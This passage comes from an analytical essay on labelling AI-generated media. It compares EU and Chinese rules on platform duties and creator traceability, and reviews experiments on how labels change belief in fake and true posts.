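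That answer is convincing for a narrow duty. If a platform only has to preserve intact marks and show them to viewers, it doesn't have to judge what a post means, and officials gain little new influence over speech. A duty to find unmarked content, however, would require the platform to inspect everything and accept many errors. But the narrow duty doesn't cover unmarked fakes, which were the main reason for involving platforms.

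### Should labels lead back to a person?

Chinese law makes it easier to identify people who evade labels, through real-name accounts, logs and the reference number in each file's hidden record. Article 12 of the labelling measures (translated by Geopolitechs) also requires services to share labelling information to help fight crime.

The European Commission doesn't want marks to identify creators. In paragraph 94 of the Guidelines, it also tells providers to delete other personal data once they no longer need it for detection. Providers don't have to record a file's full history. The Commission would prefer detectors to run on people's own devices, which would let a journalist check a leaked video without sending it to a company. Barata Mir also treats a creator's identity as personal data and notes that speakers may have a fundamental right to keep it private.

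Tracing helps when someone has done real harm. Chinese police, for example, found Xu, the author of the AI-written rumour about a celebrity, within four days. But they did so before the labelling measures applied, without the new hidden record. The case may support real-name accounts and logs, but it doesn't show that labels need to lead back to a person.

Everyone who uses these services lawfully loses some privacy. A nurse in China may decide not to make a satirical clip about her hospital's managers because it would leave a record that can identify her. A careful fraudster can avoid the record by running an open model at home, though he still needs an account to publish the result. The system therefore works best against careless offenders, and most of the loss of privacy falls on honest users.

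The EU's approach makes offenders somewhat harder to find, but not anonymous. A provider may hold account and payment data for other reasons, and investigators can request it under other laws. Users' privacy protection is also incomplete until it is settled what counts as personal data in signed metadata. Still, the EU has the better rule if the aim is to inform viewers. China's extra records help the police more than viewers, who need to know that a video is artificial but not who typed the prompt.

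### Do people believe labelled fakes less?

Labels make viewers slightly more sceptical. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's claim.

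On average, labels reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. In the first experiment, a label saying that the image was manipulated reduced belief by 0.27, while one saying only that it was AI-generated reduced belief by 0.14. If answers follow a bell curve, a reduction of 0.14 would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th percentile.

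The plain AI label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. This seems to conflict with the studies in *Drowning in AI Slop* that found lower engagement. Participants in the American experiments only said what they would do, so the results can't show what people do in a real feed.

Other studies suggest that people can accept a warning and still be influenced by the content:

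- Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. The participants watched a deep fake in which someone seemed to confess to a crime or a moral wrong. The videos continued to influence people despite the warnings.
- In an experiment with about 1,000 people, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* found that a warning accounted for about 18% of the variation in how fake people thought a video was, but only 6% of the variation in how reliable they found it. (Both figures leave out variation due to the other factors tested.) The two ratings measure different things, so this is only a rough comparison.
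- *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labels on a representative sample of British adults. The labels made the content seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy it described, but did not significantly change support for that policy.

A label on a fake video of a mayor taking a bribe may make viewers doubt the video without fully restoring her reputation. She may still need a platform to remove the video or a court to act.

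### Do labels make people doubt true content?

Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading posts, so they could not test whether labels also harm true ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this in a survey of 1,354 people from the EU and the US. Each participant saw 24 posts, each with a claim and a picture, and judged whether each claim was true. There were six posts for each combination of a true or false claim with an AI-made or human-made picture.

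One group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI-made picture. In a third group, the researchers deliberately got a third of the posts wrong by leaving AI-made pictures unlabelled and labelling human-made ones. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none:

| Claim | Picture | Effect of labels on belief | Quality of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
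| False | AI-made | Fewer people believed the claim | Better |
| True | AI-made | Fewer people believed the claim | Worse |
| False | Human-made | More people believed the claim | Worse |
| True | Human-made | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Labels helped only a little. People correctly rejected false claims with AI-made pictures 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% of the time without one. That is about one more correct answer for every 36 such posts.

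To see whether labels improved judgement overall, the researchers calculated how well people could tell true claims from false ones:

*d′* = *z*(share of true claims believed) − *z*(share of false claims believed)

The function *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A score of zero means someone believes true and false claims equally often. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Someone who believes half of the true claims would score 0.47 if they believed 32% of the false ones, and 0.41 if they believed 34%. The decline is tiny and only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels do harm. But it also counts against the hope that labels make people generally better at judging what they see.

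The participants seem to have taken the "AI-generated" label as a sign that the claim was false. An honest charity that illustrates a true report with a labelled AI picture could therefore lose readers' trust. One weakness is that the researchers could not find enough true posts with AI-made pictures, so they rewrote the captions of misleading ones.

Text has a similar problem. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that American and British participants doubted labelled headlines even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Participants assumed AI had produced the whole article. A newspaper that used AI for only a small part of its work could lose readers' trust in the same way.

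### Do unlabelled fakes gain credibility?

If viewers expect every fake to have a label, they may trust unlabelled content more. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect and first observed it with fact-checkers' warnings. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists when researchers explain to participants which items get a warning. Telling the public that EU law doesn't require private persons to label their deep fakes may therefore not prevent this misplaced trust.

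The evidence for AI labels is less consistent. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people who saw labels on some posts were more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. Labels on other posts could therefore make a misleading caption on a real photograph more believable. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that pictures and text may work differently.

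The same survey supports a weaker conclusion about AI-made fakes that lack a label. People in the group with labelling errors judged false claims with AI-made pictures less accurately than people who saw correct labels. The researchers conclude that unlabelled fakes are more convincing where other posts have labels. But people would also have done worse if the missing label had only deprived them of a warning and the fake was no more credible than in a feed without labels. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites other research in which labels increased belief in unlabelled, misleading AI content. The effect is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain.

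A duty on only makers and professional publishers leaves many private fakes without a visible label, and these could look more authentic beside labelled ones. Adding a duty on platforms would reduce the number of unlabelled fakes. But platforms that rely on detectors will also label some authentic photographs, which people may then disbelieve.

Public support for labels is stronger than the evidence that they work. About 76% of the participants who saw labels in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues wanted them on real platforms. Many also overestimated their ability to spot labeling errors. In the group where every AI-made picture had a label, 67% said they had noticed some without one. The researchers recommend explaining to users that a label shows only that content was made with AI, and using labels alongside other measures, such as removing misinformation.

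A label that warns of deception would probably protect viewers better than one that only mentions AI. In the second experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, a label with both messages reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. But a maker can't add such a warning automatically, because it can't foresee what the picture will be used to claim, and a fraudster won't add it. Platforms or fact-checkers would have to judge whether each post is misleading. That would bring back the danger of state pressure in a stronger form, because a government could influence what people believe by influencing those judgements.
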